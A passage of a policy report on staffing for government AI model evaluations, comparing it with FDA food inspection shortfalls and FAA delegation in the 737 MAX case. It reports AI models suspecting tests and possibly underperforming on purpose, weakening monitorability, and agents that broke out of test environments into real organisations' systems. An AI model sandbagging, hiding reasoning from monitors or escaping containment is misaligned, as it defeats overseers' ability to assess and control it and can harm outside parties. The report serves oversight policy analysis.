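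A chatbot's recipe may also be wrong. The US center's biology benchmark measures whether a model answers and in how much detail, but not whether the answer is accurate. Judging accuracy takes a biologist, who for some weapons needs a security clearance. The center can draw on a taskforce it leads, whose members include the National Security Agency, the National Institutes of Health and the departments of energy, defense and homeland security.

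Finally, someone has to turn the scores into a conclusion. The center borrows a method from exam marking called item response theory. It assigns each AI model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ, and estimates both from all the results together. The probability that the model solves the task is

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

so a model has an even chance on a task whose difficulty matches its ability. On the center's published scale, an extra 400 points means ten times the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds on a given task were about 14 times better. The GLM-5.2 comparison used 15 benchmarks and 35 models. A new body without a stock of old results would have to test many older models before it could place a new one.

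Writing up and approving an evaluation can take longer than running a quick test. CAISI (2026) dated its GLM-5.2 assessment July 8 but published it on July 17, and the text includes a company valuation from that day. METR made its observations on Mythos 5.2 on September 23 and published them on November 9, after Anthropic had reviewed the text.

### How long published evaluations took

The evaluation bodies publish dates more often than hours worked. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro* (2026) gives April 23 as the model's release date, so the comparison can include DeepSeek.

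| Model and tester | Time to results | What the results covered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, UK institute | 6 days after the announcement: The New York Times | Cyber abilities |
| Kimi K3, UK institute and US center | 7 days after release: UK AISI and CAISI | One exploit benchmark and one simulated network |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, US center | 8 days after release: CAISI, NVIDIA | Nine ability benchmarks |
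| GLM-5.2, US center | 22 days to the report's date, 31 to publication: CAISI | Nine ability benchmarks, plus hijacking and safeguards |

A public body can therefore produce useful results in about a week if it has its tests ready and keeps the scope narrow. The six days for Mythos Preview probably understate the time needed, because testers may have had the model before Anthropic announced it. The other three models were already available to the public, so none of these figures shows how long a full pre-release evaluation takes.

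The UK institute had studied more than 30 frontier systems in two years, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The US center had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, but NIST's public list of its work includes only a handful of reports on named models. The administration halted publication in June, though the halt had eased by mid-July, at least for reports on Chinese models.

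These totals give a rough upper limit on the work behind an average evaluation. The center's first joint pre-release evaluation with the UK institute appeared in November 2024, about 18 months before the count of 40 evaluations. If the center had 35 staff throughout, a little over a third of the UK institute's roughly 100, and each worked 44 weeks a year only on evaluations, they would have supplied about 2,300 person-weeks, or 58 per evaluation. The actual average was probably well below that, since staff also wrote guidelines and dealt with other agencies, and some of the 40 evaluations may have been small.

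### How many people an evaluation needs

The capacity calculation is simple:

people needed at once = person-weeks of work ÷ weeks available before release

The example below assumes that a thorough evaluation of one model takes 40 person-weeks. The division of that time between steps is illustrative, because the center's reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 don't include staff hours.

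| Step | Person-weeks | What specialists still do |
|---|---|---|
| Access and setup | 2 | Agree terms, connect the model, reproduce known results |
| Updating tests | 10 | Design tasks and decide what counts as success |
| Elicitation | 6 | Try different prompts, tools and token budgets |
| Running tests | 4 | Repair failed runs and watch for dangerous behavior |
| Transcripts and cheating | 8 | Check automated labels and look for flawed questions |
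| Testing safeguards | 4 | Invent new ways round refusals |
| Expert review | 3 | Judge whether dangerous answers would work |
| Report | 3 | Interpret, write and get approval |

Evaluating one model takes 10 people if the developer gives four weeks' notice before release. The number rises quickly with less notice or when several companies release models at the same time.

| Weeks before release | One model | Two at once | Three at once |
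|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| 4 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| 1 | 40 | 80 | 120 |

The total work in a year depends on how many models are released. Evaluating 12 models would take 480 person-weeks, or 11 people working 44 weeks each, and 24 models would take 22 people. Twelve is probably too low, because four notable Chinese models came out between April 23 and August 14, 2026, and American companies released several more.

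Average workload understates the staff needed in busy periods. If release dates fell at random and testers had four weeks for each model, three or more models would be under test 7% of the time at 12 releases a year, but 28% of the time at 24. At the higher rate, a body with 22 testers would be short-staffed for more than a quarter of the year, even though it had enough people for the year's total work.

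Shorter notice makes overlaps less common, but it requires more people to work on the same model at once. They cannot all start on the first day, because nobody can read a transcript before the test has run. Forty people are unlikely to finish in one week what ten people finish in four, so the bottom row of the table is optimistic. With one week's notice, a tester would more likely run fewer tests, as the two institutes did with Kimi K3.

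### What the proposed budgets would buy

Besides its $84 million estimate for the full list of tasks, IFP, which argues for a larger US center, priced a limited version at $26 million a year. To calculate the cost per person, it multiplied a salary of $195,200 by 1.8 to cover benefits and other costs of employment at NIST, which gives $351,360. It added 10% for other overheads, then added 10% of the new total for contracts and grants and 8% of it for computing, which brings the cost to about $456,000 per person.

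Dividing IFP's two budgets by $351,360 gives almost exactly 57 and 184 people, so IFP probably used that figure to calculate them. Its costs for each group of tasks also divide neatly by that figure, implying 70 people to develop evaluations and standards, 39 to monitor AI and run evaluations, 29 to share findings and work with industry, and 10 to bring in outside expertise. The other 36 of the 184 would be leaders and support staff.

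About 59% of the staff would therefore build or run tests. If the same share held at every size, the budgets would buy the following:

| Annual budget | All staff | Building and running tests |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million (2026 appropriation) | 22 | 13 |
| $26 million (IFP's limited center) | 57 | 34 |
| $27 million (president's request for 2027) | 59 | 35 |
| $84 million (IFP's equipped center) | 184 | 109 |

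Under the assumptions above, 13 testers could evaluate one model in about three weeks if no other model arrived. They would also have to cover cyber attacks, biology, chemistry and agents between them, so one resignation could leave a subject without an expert. With 35 testers, the center could evaluate three models at once on four weeks' notice. With 109, it could evaluate two on one week's notice, if that many people could work together productively. The president's request looks adequate for a steady flow of models with a month's warning, but not for sudden releases.

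The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a Washington research and policy group, published a higher estimate. FAS's *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a center with 80–150 technical staff, an annual budget of $67–155 million and a further $155–275 million in setup costs. The annual budget works out to about $840,000 per technical employee at the low end of both ranges and just over $1 million at the high end. IFP's equipped center would cost about $570,000 for each of the 148 people outside leadership and support.

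The proposals differ in scope. FAS wants the center to give the president emergency warnings, do its own safety research, and have a building secure enough to hold a company's model weights, which a foreign government might try to steal. The building could hold between 128 and 512 advanced chips, far fewer than the 16,000 Meta used to train one of its 2024 models. Most testing today does not need such a building, because evaluators use closed models through the developers' own services. The building would matter for tests that examine a model's internal workings or use nuclear secrets.

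Neither estimate is an official costing. A fellow in a six-month, part-time policy programme wrote the FAS memo, and IFP based its figures on conversations with evaluation organisations and on staffing at bodies like the UK institute. Neither document includes a cost per evaluation or a budget adjustment for companies releasing models twice as often. IFP also used the same salary for all staff, which it says overstates the cost of administrators and understates the cost of senior scientists, who are hard to hire under government pay limits.

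IFP's most doubtful assumption is that tests, once built, can run for "many years" before they need major updates. IFP uses this assumption to argue that the center could build tests first and later move the engineers to other work. Recent results suggest that the center would need many of those engineers to keep building tests.

### Why the workload keeps changing

A test stops being useful when every strong model passes it. In the GLM-5.2 report, all five models with published scores got between 95% and 100% on three mathematics benchmarks, so the scores barely distinguished them. Harder tests also become less useful as models improve. Around the end of April 2026, GPT-5.5 became only the second model to finish The Last Ones, one of the UK institute's simulated attacks. By late July, four publicly released closed models had finished it, and Kimi K3 had done so in one of its ten attempts.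 When METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, it could not establish an upper limit on the model's ability and said it would need to develop more hard tasks.

Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, argues that some models now keep improving even when they use far more computing on a task than they ever did in training. If so, a tester who stops at 100 million tokens learns what the model can do with that many, but an attacker who can pay for more might get further.

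Testing agents also requires security work. In August 2026 the UK institute, the best-staffed of the public testing bodies, disclosed that agents in one of its cyber tests had acted against real people and organisations. It paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, and several of its teams worked on tighter internet controls and live monitoring. Most testing could resume only around the start of October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

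Test results are harder to interpret when a model suspects it is being tested. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deceptive behavior, cites models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta whose written reasoning raised the possibility that they might be in a test. This matters most in tests of whether a model behaves as its makers intend, because good behavior under observation is weak evidence of good behavior elsewhere. The problem is less serious for tests of ability, because suspecting a test does not enable a model to complete a difficult attack, though it could still fail on purpose to hide an ability.

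A model's suspicion that it is being tested does not prove that it changed its behavior. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on LessWrong, cheema (2026) examined Anthropic's finding that awareness of a test shaped a choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. According to the post, Anthropic gave little indication of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. To find out, a tester would have to run the same situation with and without signs of a test and compare the results, which could roughly double the number of runs.

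More realistic tests would help, but they are hard to make. In April 2026 the UK institute put an agent in a closed test environment and tried to hide where it was. The agent still identified the institute by name and worked out who was operating it. According to Apollo Research, a primary way to detect whether a model suspects it is being tested is to read its written reasoning, when developers let evaluators see it. In its study of cheating, the UK institute did not have full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5. Reasoning may also become a poorer guide. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a December report from the UK institute, found in pre-release testing that many properties that help people monitor AI systems were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

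Other developments reduce the work, computing or money that an evaluation takes. The US center has a system that generates attacks on AI agents and keeps improving the ones that succeed. The UK institute has released a tool that saves computing by no longer repeating a test once the result is precise enough. Some models are also cheaper to run, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro, which cost less than a comparable American model on five of the seven benchmarks that the center used to compare costs.

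Sharing tools, tasks and testing work may save the most staff time for small bodies. The UK institute gives away Inspect, the software it built to run evaluations, and the US center used it to evaluate GLM-5.2. Carnegie Mellon University developed ExploitBench, so neither government had to write its 41 tasks. Two bodies can also split the work of testing one model, though they then have fewer independent results to compare.

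Automation helps most with running tests and reading transcripts, but the need to replace worn-out benchmarks adds to the work of designing tests. In the example of a 40-person-week evaluation, halving the time spent on transcripts would save 4 person-weeks, but doubling the time spent designing tests would add 10. With the total at 46 person-weeks, a body with four weeks' notice would need 12 people for each model instead of 10.

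## When required checks outnumber inspectors: food safety and the EU AI Office

If a few new models arrive together, a small team could be unable to test them all. The FDA has had a similar shortfall in food inspections since Congress set targets for it in 2011. Auditors have counted the inspections it missed, which makes it possible to see what an understaffed agency drops, how it copes and who bears the consequences. The EU's AI Office has legal powers similar to those the FDA has over most foods. It can investigate and punish companies, but they do not need its approval before they sell.

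### What Congress required

The FDA oversees nearly 80% of the US food supply, including fruit, vegetables, dairy, processed foods and most seafood. The Food Safety Modernization Act, signed in January 2011, was meant to prevent illness instead of reacting to it, and set two kinds of inspection target.

How often the FDA must inspect a food plant in the United States depends on the plant's risk, which is based on the food it handles, its past compliance and the quality of its safety controls. The FDA had five years to inspect every high-risk plant once, and must now return at least every three years. It had seven years to inspect the others, and must now return at least every five. At the end of fiscal 2023 the FDA was responsible for about 75,000 domestic plants, of which just over 17,000 were high-risk. Spread evenly over those intervals, the required inspections come to about 17,300 a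 year (17,000 ÷ 3 plus 58,000 ÷ 5).

For foreign plants, Congress chose a rising number. The FDA had to inspect at least 600 in the first year and at least double the previous year's number in each of the next five years:

600 → 1,200 → 2,400 → 4,800 → 9,600 → 19,200

The act could also mean that the FDA must double the number of inspections it actually did the year before, but the FDA reads it as a fixed target of 19,200 for 2016 and every year since. Congress did not have an FDA estimate of how many foreign inspections would keep imported food safe. The agency first produced one, of 4,695 inspections, in 2023.

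### The cost estimate and the missing fees

Before the act passed, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of bills, expected the FDA to need about $1.4 billion over five years to comply. The news organization ProPublica reported that Congress approved only a fraction of that. Susan Mayne, who ran the FDA's food center until 2023, told ProPublica that Congress had never provided the money the agency thought it needed for foreign inspections.

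The CBO's $1.4 billion estimate probably left out the most expensive period. Another CBO figure for the same bill covers 2011 to 2015. If the estimate covered the same years, it ended just before the target for foreign inspections reached 19,200 a year. At the FDA's 2024 average of $38,700 per foreign inspection, meeting that target would cost $743 million a year, more than half of the CBO's five-year total.

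The Congressional Research Service's *Food Safety in the 111th Congress* (2010) reported that objections to the projected cost of the FDA Food Safety Modernization Act were holding it up in the Senate. Tom Coburn, an Oklahoma Republican, opposed the bill and argued in *Detailed Concerns with S. 510, the FDA Food Safety Modernization Act* that passing it without funding could "shackle the FDA with unfunded mandates". He also expected the agency to cut corners in regulating drugs and medical devices to pay for food inspections.

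Fees on food companies could have supplied some of the money. The House passed a version of the bill in 2009 that would have charged most food facilities $500 a year to register. The Senate version, which became law, included fees only for narrow purposes, such as reinspecting a plant that had failed inspection. President Obama's later budgets asked for broader food fees, but food companies opposed them as a tax that would raise prices, and Congress did not approve them. Even if all of the roughly 200,000 domestic and foreign facilities registered with the FDA in 2023 had paid the House fee, it would have raised at most $100 million a year, less than the $280 million a year that the CBO estimate implied was needed.

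### What the auditors found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. Its January 2025 report, *FDA Food Safety Inspections*, shows that the FDA missed its domestic inspection targets every year from fiscal 2018 to 2023, though only narrowly at first. In 2019 the agency failed to visit about 7% of the high-risk plants that were due. That share rose to 40% in 2020 and 49% in 2021, and for other plants it reached nearly 74%. FDA officials blamed a 35-day government shutdown in fiscal 2019 and then the pandemic.

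Overdue plants stay on the list and add to the next year's work. In fiscal 2023, 22,414 domestic plants were due, about 5,000 more than if inspections were spread evenly across years. Inspectors completed 7,590 inspections, attempted another 3,481 and did not get to the remaining 11,343. In an attempt, an investigator arrives but cannot inspect, for example because the plant is not operating that day or has gone out of business. Attempts help keep the list of plants accurate, but the FDA also counts them toward its targets, and they make up nearly a third of the domestic inspections it has counted since 2018.

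The FDA never came close to its target for foreign inspections. It averaged 917 a year from 2018 to 2023, about 5% of the target, and peaked at 1,727 in 2019. The table shows roughly how many staff different numbers of inspections would require. It assumes that each full-time foreign investigator completes 17 to 18 inspections a year, based on GAO's report that 20 such investigators did about 35% of foreign inspections in 2024. Investigators who normally inspect domestic plants did the rest.

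| Foreign inspections a year | Annual cost | Full-time foreign investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1,008 (FDA's projection for fiscal 2024) | $39 million | 57 |
| 1,727 (best year, 2019) | $67 million | 98 |
| 4,695 (FDA's 2023 estimate of the best target) | $182 million | 266 |
| 19,200 (the FDA's reading of the act) | $743 million | 1,090 |

In July 2024 the FDA had 432 investigators for all food inspections, domestic and foreign. This was 90% of its authorized number, which implies about 48 vacancies. Nearly a quarter of the 432 were already eligible to retire, and training a new investigator takes about two years.

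Vacancies explain little of the gap, because even a full staff would have been too small for the required inspections. Filling all 48 vacant posts would have added 11% to the workforce. If completed domestic inspections had risen by the same proportion in 2023, inspectors would have reached about 840 of the more than 11,000 plants they missed.

An impossible target also stops being useful for planning. In 2015, GAO asked the FDA to work out how many foreign inspections it needed and to tell Congress if the answer was not 19,200. The FDA finished the analysis in May 2023 and arrived at 4,695, but it did not send the result to Congress, so Congress kept the higher target without seeing the agency's own estimate. The FDA lacked the staff for even 4,695 inspections, so it set the estimate aside and planned around the number it could manage.

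### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

The FDA told GAO that it would increase staffing in 2025. Instead, it lost about one in five of its food and drug safety workers to the Trump administration's cuts and the departures that followed, according to ProPublica.

The administration had promised to spare food inspectors, and it mainly cut their support staff. The divisions that arranged travel and budgets lost 65% of their staff. Investigators had to book their own flights and obtain their own visas, and a former employee said unpaid expense claims passed $1 million. Some investigators became reluctant to travel, and many senior ones retired, including people who had been training new hires. By the end of July 2025, foreign inspections were down nearly 30% from similar periods in the previous two years.

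To check whether delays in publishing data could explain the fall, ProPublica ran the same analysis on domestic inspections and found that they had continued almost uninterrupted. A reporting delay is therefore an unlikely explanation. The result also supports the staff's account, since foreign trips depend much more on administrators. An evaluation body that keeps its scientists but cuts the people who handle contracts, computers and security clearances might lose testing capacity in the same way.

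In June 2025 the inspector general of the FDA's parent department reported that the agency was still not inspecting all domestic food facilities within the required intervals, and was doing fewer inspections than before the pandemic (HHS OIG, *FDA Food Safety Inspections of Domestic Food Facilities*, 2025). Foreign inspections were still nearly 35% below their 2019 level in September 2026 (Perrone, *Cyclospora outbreak followed years of declining FDA foreign inspections*, 2026). Michael Rogers, who spent almost 35 years in FDA inspection jobs, told Perrone that the agency "just can't achieve what is required".

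### How the FDA copes

The FDA first inspects the plants it considers riskiest. This is sensible, but a plant with a clean record and an apparently safe product may wait a long time for an inspection, and a new problem there can go unnoticed. The ranking also depends partly on what earlier inspections found, so as inspections become less frequent, the FDA has to choose plants using older information.

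The FDA also pays states to inspect on its behalf. States carried out about a third of routine inspections from 2018 to 2023, according to GAO. Agri-Pulse's *FDA has not met food inspection targets since 2018* puts their share higher, at half of inspections at food processing facilities. GAO's figure is better for judging the 2011 targets because it comes from FDA data on the routine inspections that count toward them. Using states adds inspectors who are already nearby but leaves the FDA dependent on other governments' staffing. Agri-Pulse also reported that the FDA had been giving state and local programmes about $34 million and was warning them to expect less. CBS News' *FDA making plans to end its routine food safety inspections, sources say* described a plan to leave all routine food inspections to state and local authorities, which would greatly increase that dependence.

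Remote reviews, in which investigators examine records and watch video of a plant, became useful when travel was impossible. The FDA completed only 315 in four years, and they do not count toward its targets. The company under review also largely decides what a remote investigator sees. When an FDA investigator visited a Chinese maker of soy protein powder in 2023, he found live insects in the workshop and dirty water outside. When he tried to photograph the pests, company officials blocked him from a packaging room. He also found that the company had been supplying fake bacteria tests. A reviewer who relied on its paperwork might have concluded that the powder was safe.

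Shorter visits have a similar weakness. The administration has begun piloting one-day inspections, but Rogers and other former officials told Perrone that documenting serious problems can take a week or more.

The FDA has also moved deadlines. Starting in fiscal 2024, it made a one-time change to lower-risk plants' schedules so that investigators could reach overdue high-risk plants. The lower-risk plants wait longer, but the FDA still measures its performance against the act's five-year interval, so the change does not hide the shortfall. In March 2025, it gave companies more time to comply with a rule meant to speed up tracing and removing contaminated food. That delay makes it harder to limit an outbreak that inspections failed to prevent.

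### Missed inspections and outbreaks

It is much harder to show that missed inspections make people ill. CBS News' *How Trump admin cuts have compromised food safety* reported in July 2026 that more than 11,000 people in 41 states had fallen ill since May from cyclospora, a parasite. Investigators linked the outbreak to lettuce and a Mexican farm. The outbreak followed years of falling foreign inspections and deep staff cuts, but the timing does not prove that either caused it. A farm inspected every few years could still become contaminated between visits.

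A 2023 hepatitis A outbreak provides somewhat better evidence. FDA investigators went to a Mexican strawberry farm only after about 20 people had been hospitalized. They cited 11 violations, including dirty hand-washing water and a toilet with nowhere to wash hands. An earlier visit could plausibly have found such conditions. Public data did not show a return visit to check that the farm had fixed the violations, even though its products were still entering the United States.

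Comparing outbreaks at inspected and uninspected plants would not show whether inspections prevent them, because the FDA sends investigators to plants it already suspects. Inspected plants could therefore have more outbreaks even if inspections prevent many. The FDA has done little to fill this gap. According to a later GAO report, the agency put implementing its food safety rules ahead of assessing their results. The data have also worsened. In July 2025 the administration cut the number of infections that a joint federal and state surveillance programme had to track from eight to two, dropping cyclospora among others.

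Mayne points out that inspections are only one safeguard. The FDA also checks goods at the border and requires importers to verify their suppliers, and many buyers pay for private audits. Missed inspections still probably leave dangerous conditions undiscovered for longer, since inspectors often find such conditions when they visit. The number of illnesses that more inspections would have prevented is unknown.

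### Why meat is different

Food companies lose little when the FDA falls behind on inspections, because a plant that is two years overdue can keep selling. But a slaughterhouse may not operate without a government inspector present, and a plant that processes meat needs an inspector during each shift.

Meat companies have a reason to want enough inspectors, because their plants can't operate without them. In 2013 the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) warned that automatic budget cuts would force it to send meat inspectors home without pay, which would close thousands of plants. Meat companies lobbied against the closures, and Congress moved $55 million to keep the inspectors working. The FDA's missed inspections, by contrast, build up for years without interrupting any company's operations.

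The staff losses of 2025 and 2026 have produced a similar reaction. USDA's inspection service lost 786 inspectors, investigators and veterinarians between January 2025 and June 2026, about 11% of those groups, according to *FSIS Staffing Losses Put Small Meat Processing at Risk* (Zaks, 2026). The service lost 56% of its food inspectors, who check animals and meat products, but only 2% of a much larger group who oversee plants' safety plans. Zaks, writing for a coalition that represents farmers, argued for rebuilding the inspection workforce, partly because small processors could otherwise lose access to inspectors.

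These cases support a general rule that a shortage of government staff delays companies that need approval to sell and costs them money, but leaves the public with unchecked products when no approval is needed. Even requiring approval does not protect the public completely. Zaks notes that the number of meat plants has not fallen, so the remaining inspectors must each cover more plants in the same time. They may therefore check less carefully. Companies facing a delay can also press for quicker checks, or for permission to do the checking themselves, rather than for more government inspectors.

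The power to demand access does not solve the problem either. If a foreign food company refuses an FDA inspection, the agency can add it to a list of firms whose products may be stopped at the border. This gives companies a reason to accept inspections, but only when the FDA requests them.

### The AI Office's first four months of enforcement

The AI Act lets developers sell a frontier model that the AI Office has not evaluated, much as food companies can sell their products without an FDA inspection. The act does not require the office to complete a set number of evaluations, so auditors could not count missed evaluations the way GAO counted the FDA's missed inspections.

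According to Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the office normally starts by requesting information. It then evaluates a model if the answers are not enough or if its panel of scientific experts warns of a serious risk. It can appoint independent experts for the evaluation and ask for source code. Before the office demands changes, a company can offer commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding instead of continuing the case.

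| Power | Known use by December 6, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Request information | First used on August 24; further requests to OpenAI and Anthropic in October |
| Evaluate a model under the new powers | None announced |
| Require changes, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None announced |
| Fine a company | None announced |

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, three weeks after its enforcement powers began, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI companies. Companies whose models pose systemic risks got extra questions. Mätzler described the office's earlier approach as very cooperative.

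In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, explained what the AI Office wanted to know. The office asked some leading developers how they prevented people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they gave outside evaluators, and how they monitored models after release. It did not ask every developer, because it had already been in close contact with some. It also asked more than 30 companies how they complied with copyright rules. A company that ignores a request can expect another, and then a possible fine.

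By September the Commission's language had hardened. Asked about OpenAI's runaway agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

In October the office sent new requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had broken out of test environments and into other organizations' systems over the summer. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

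At the start of December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic but had not opened them. Citing Bloomberg, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that proceedings could begin that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson said the Commission had only requested information and was still assessing the replies.

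The delay may be partly due to staffing, but it also has legal causes that hiring more evaluators would not resolve. The AI Act exempts research, and the agents escaped during testing. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks, but lawyers have disputed whether the act applies, as Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) both reported.

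Four months is also a short time by EU standards. The closest precedent is the Digital Services Act, under which the Commission supervises large online platforms. The act's main duties for those platforms took effect in August 2023, and the Commission opened its first formal case, against X, that December. According to Christoph, none of the early cases led to a fine within a year. If the Commission opens cases against OpenAI and Anthropic around the turn of the year, it will have moved about as fast as it did against X, with a smaller team. That is a reasonable pace for a legal case, but companies could release several frontier models in four months.

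### How many people the office needs

Doubts about the office's staffing arose before its powers took effect. According to The Next Web, five members of the European Parliament from several political groups wrote to the Commission on May 18, 2026. Brando Benifei, Sergey Lagodinsky, Kim van Sparrentak, Axel Voss and Kristian Vigenin warned that the office's resources did "not appear aligned with the scale and complexity of its foreseen tasks". Pour Demain, a think tank, recommended having at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models.

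The Commission responds that it is already hiring and has outside help. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reported that two units, one for regulation and compliance and one for the risks of the most advanced models, had a total of 71 people. The Commission expected about 40 more posts across the two units during 2027. It has set up a panel of 60 independent experts and appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, as chief scientific adviser. Virkkunen has added that the EU's cybersecurity agency supports the office's parent department (Pisonero Hernández). The outside experts can help judge evidence, but they are not full-time staff who can spend weeks running tests.

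Whether the 40 new posts are enough depends on which staff Pour Demain's recommended 160 includes. If it includes both units, they would have 111 people once all the posts were filled and would need another 49 by 2030. If it includes only people who work on the most advanced models, the safety unit would have about 80, half the recommended number, even if it received every new post. The first comparison is probably too generous, because the compliance unit has other work. Recent changes to the AI Act also gave the office more to do, including supervising some AI products built by the same company as the underlying model.

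Even so, the EU's shortage is much easier to fix than the FDA's. The FDA would need over 1,000 full-time foreign investigators to meet the target it was given, while the AI Office has only a few frontier developers to watch. At the earlier illustrative figure of 40 person-weeks per evaluation, 40 people working 44 weeks a year could evaluate 44 models if they did nothing else, or 11 if they spent a quarter of their time on it. The safety unit is probably large enough to test some important models each year if it has people with the right skills, access to the models and outside evaluators for specialist subjects. It is too small to do this while also investigating several incidents and answering developers' questions.

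Emergencies could easily take up that time. FDA officials told GAO that outbreaks pull investigators away from routine inspections that might prevent the next outbreak. The AI Office faces the same risk if staff who could evaluate new models spend the winter studying what OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents did last summer.

The alternative is to rely more on companies' own reports. Uuk describes an open letter in which Pour Demain, two other organizations, and several researchers and politicians warned that the act's most demanding duties already depend on developers' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing use and evaluation results, and to follow its information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market. The new posts will help verify such claims only if enough go to people who can test models, and the Commission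 plans to divide the posts between the safety unit and the compliance unit.

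## Letting companies certify themselves: aviation and the developers' own tests

Aviation regulators have relied on companies' own findings for decades. An aircraft maker cannot sell a new design until the FAA approves it, so a shortage of FAA engineers would delay sales, much as a shortage of meat inspectors would close slaughterhouses. The FAA mostly avoids such delays by letting manufacturers' employees make findings on the agency's behalf, a practice called delegation.

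### How the FAA delegates

To get an airliner certified, the manufacturer must show that each part of the design meets the FAA's rules, and someone acting for the FAA must check the evidence and agree. Under delegation, that person works for the manufacturer. The FAA has delegated this work for more than 50 years, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the committee's Democratic staff. The agency has too few people to check everything, and manufacturers' engineers know their own products best. The FAA has delegated more as aircraft have become more complex.

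A 2005 rule combined several older arrangements into one programme, Organization Designation Authorization. The FAA authorizes a company by letter to run a certification unit. The unit's staff stay on the company's payroll but represent the FAA when they check a design. The FAA is supposed to keep new or safety-critical features for its own engineers and delegate only what is low-risk and well understood. When the unit has finished its inspections and tests, the FAA reviews the riskier parts of the work and issues the certificate itself.

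In practice, company units do most of the checking. In 2018, four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft. The 2005 programme also gave the FAA much less control over which employees did this work.

An FAA office in Seattle supervises Boeing's unit. In June 2020 the Transportation Department's inspector general counted 42 staff in that office and about 1,500 members in Boeing's unit, or about one FAA employee for every 36 unit members. *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (Gates, 2021) reports a later count of 47 staff, or about one for every 32 members.

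The ratio probably overstates the shortage, since a supervisor does not have to repeat everybody's work and other FAA offices also examined Boeing's aircraft. But only 23 of the 42 were engineers, and they had to supervise the unit as well as certify the features that the FAA had not delegated to it. The inspector general had found in 2015 that the agency's oversight of company units often caught paperwork errors instead of safety problems.

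### How the FAA missed the flaw in the 737 MAX

Boeing designed the 737 MAX as an update of an aircraft the FAA first certified in 1967. The new model's larger engines, mounted in a different position, made it less stable in some conditions. Boeing corrected this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots by moving the horizontal stabilizer, a surface at the tail. MCAS relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down when the angle was safe.

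Boeing wrote the safety assessment of MCAS and decided how to present the system to the FAA. The agency relied on manufacturers to identify significant changes from earlier models. Boeing did not list MCAS as one, so the FAA did not focus on it, according to Gates. At a meeting in June 2013, Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might lead to more certification work and pilot training. A member of Boeing's certification unit agreed to the plan.

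Other unit members had information that might have changed the FAA's view. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes pilots respond within four seconds. Four unit members knew about the test, but the House committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In 2015 a unit member asked whether a single faulty sensor could cause trouble, and in 2016 a unit member questioned whether pilots could cope if MCAS activated repeatedly. Boeing did not properly address the 2016 concerns, and the unit member did not take them to the FAA. The FAA's rules did not always require unit members to pass on such information.

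Boeing originally designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed. The most dangerous change came late, in March 2016, when two senior managers approved a version that could also move the stabilizer at low speed, so that the aircraft would meet the FAA's requirements for behavior near a stall. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, describes this as a change from a fairly benign system to a much more aggressive one. Boeing did not consistently update its safety documents to reflect the change.

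Hours after the managers approved the new version, Boeing asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed to this did not know about the redesign. The House investigators could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

The FAA's test pilots learned of the change in the summer of 2016. Boeing mentioned it in briefings but played down its importance. The FAA's certification engineers and the staff who approved pilot training told the inspector general that they were unaware of it, according to Courthouse News. Boeing had also failed to submit certification documents describing the change (AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020)).

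Meanwhile, the FAA was delegating more of the work to Boeing's unit, which had 28 of 87 certification tasks in 2013 and 79 of 91 by November 2016. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017.

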